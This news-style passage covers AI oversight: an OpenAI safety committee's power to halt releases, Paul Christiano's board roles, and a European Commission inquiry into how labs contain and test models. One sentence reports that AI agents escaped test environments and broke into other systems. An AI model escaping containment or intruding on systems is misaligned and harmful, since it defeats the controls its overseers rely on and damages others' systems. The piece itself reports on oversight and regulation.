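Under OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general, the committee can stop a release even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds, Stokel-Walker reports. No investor is known to have won a comparable power. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher whom OpenAI's old board had considered as a director, joined the Foundation's board and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. An investor might request this kind of access for itself, but Christiano represents the nonprofit.

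The Commission's powers are new, and it is unclear how far they extend. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into other systems. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption in the EU's AI Act covers such tests, according to The Next Web. If they are right, the Commission would have clear authority over models on sale in Europe but not over some of the most dangerous work done before they go on sale.
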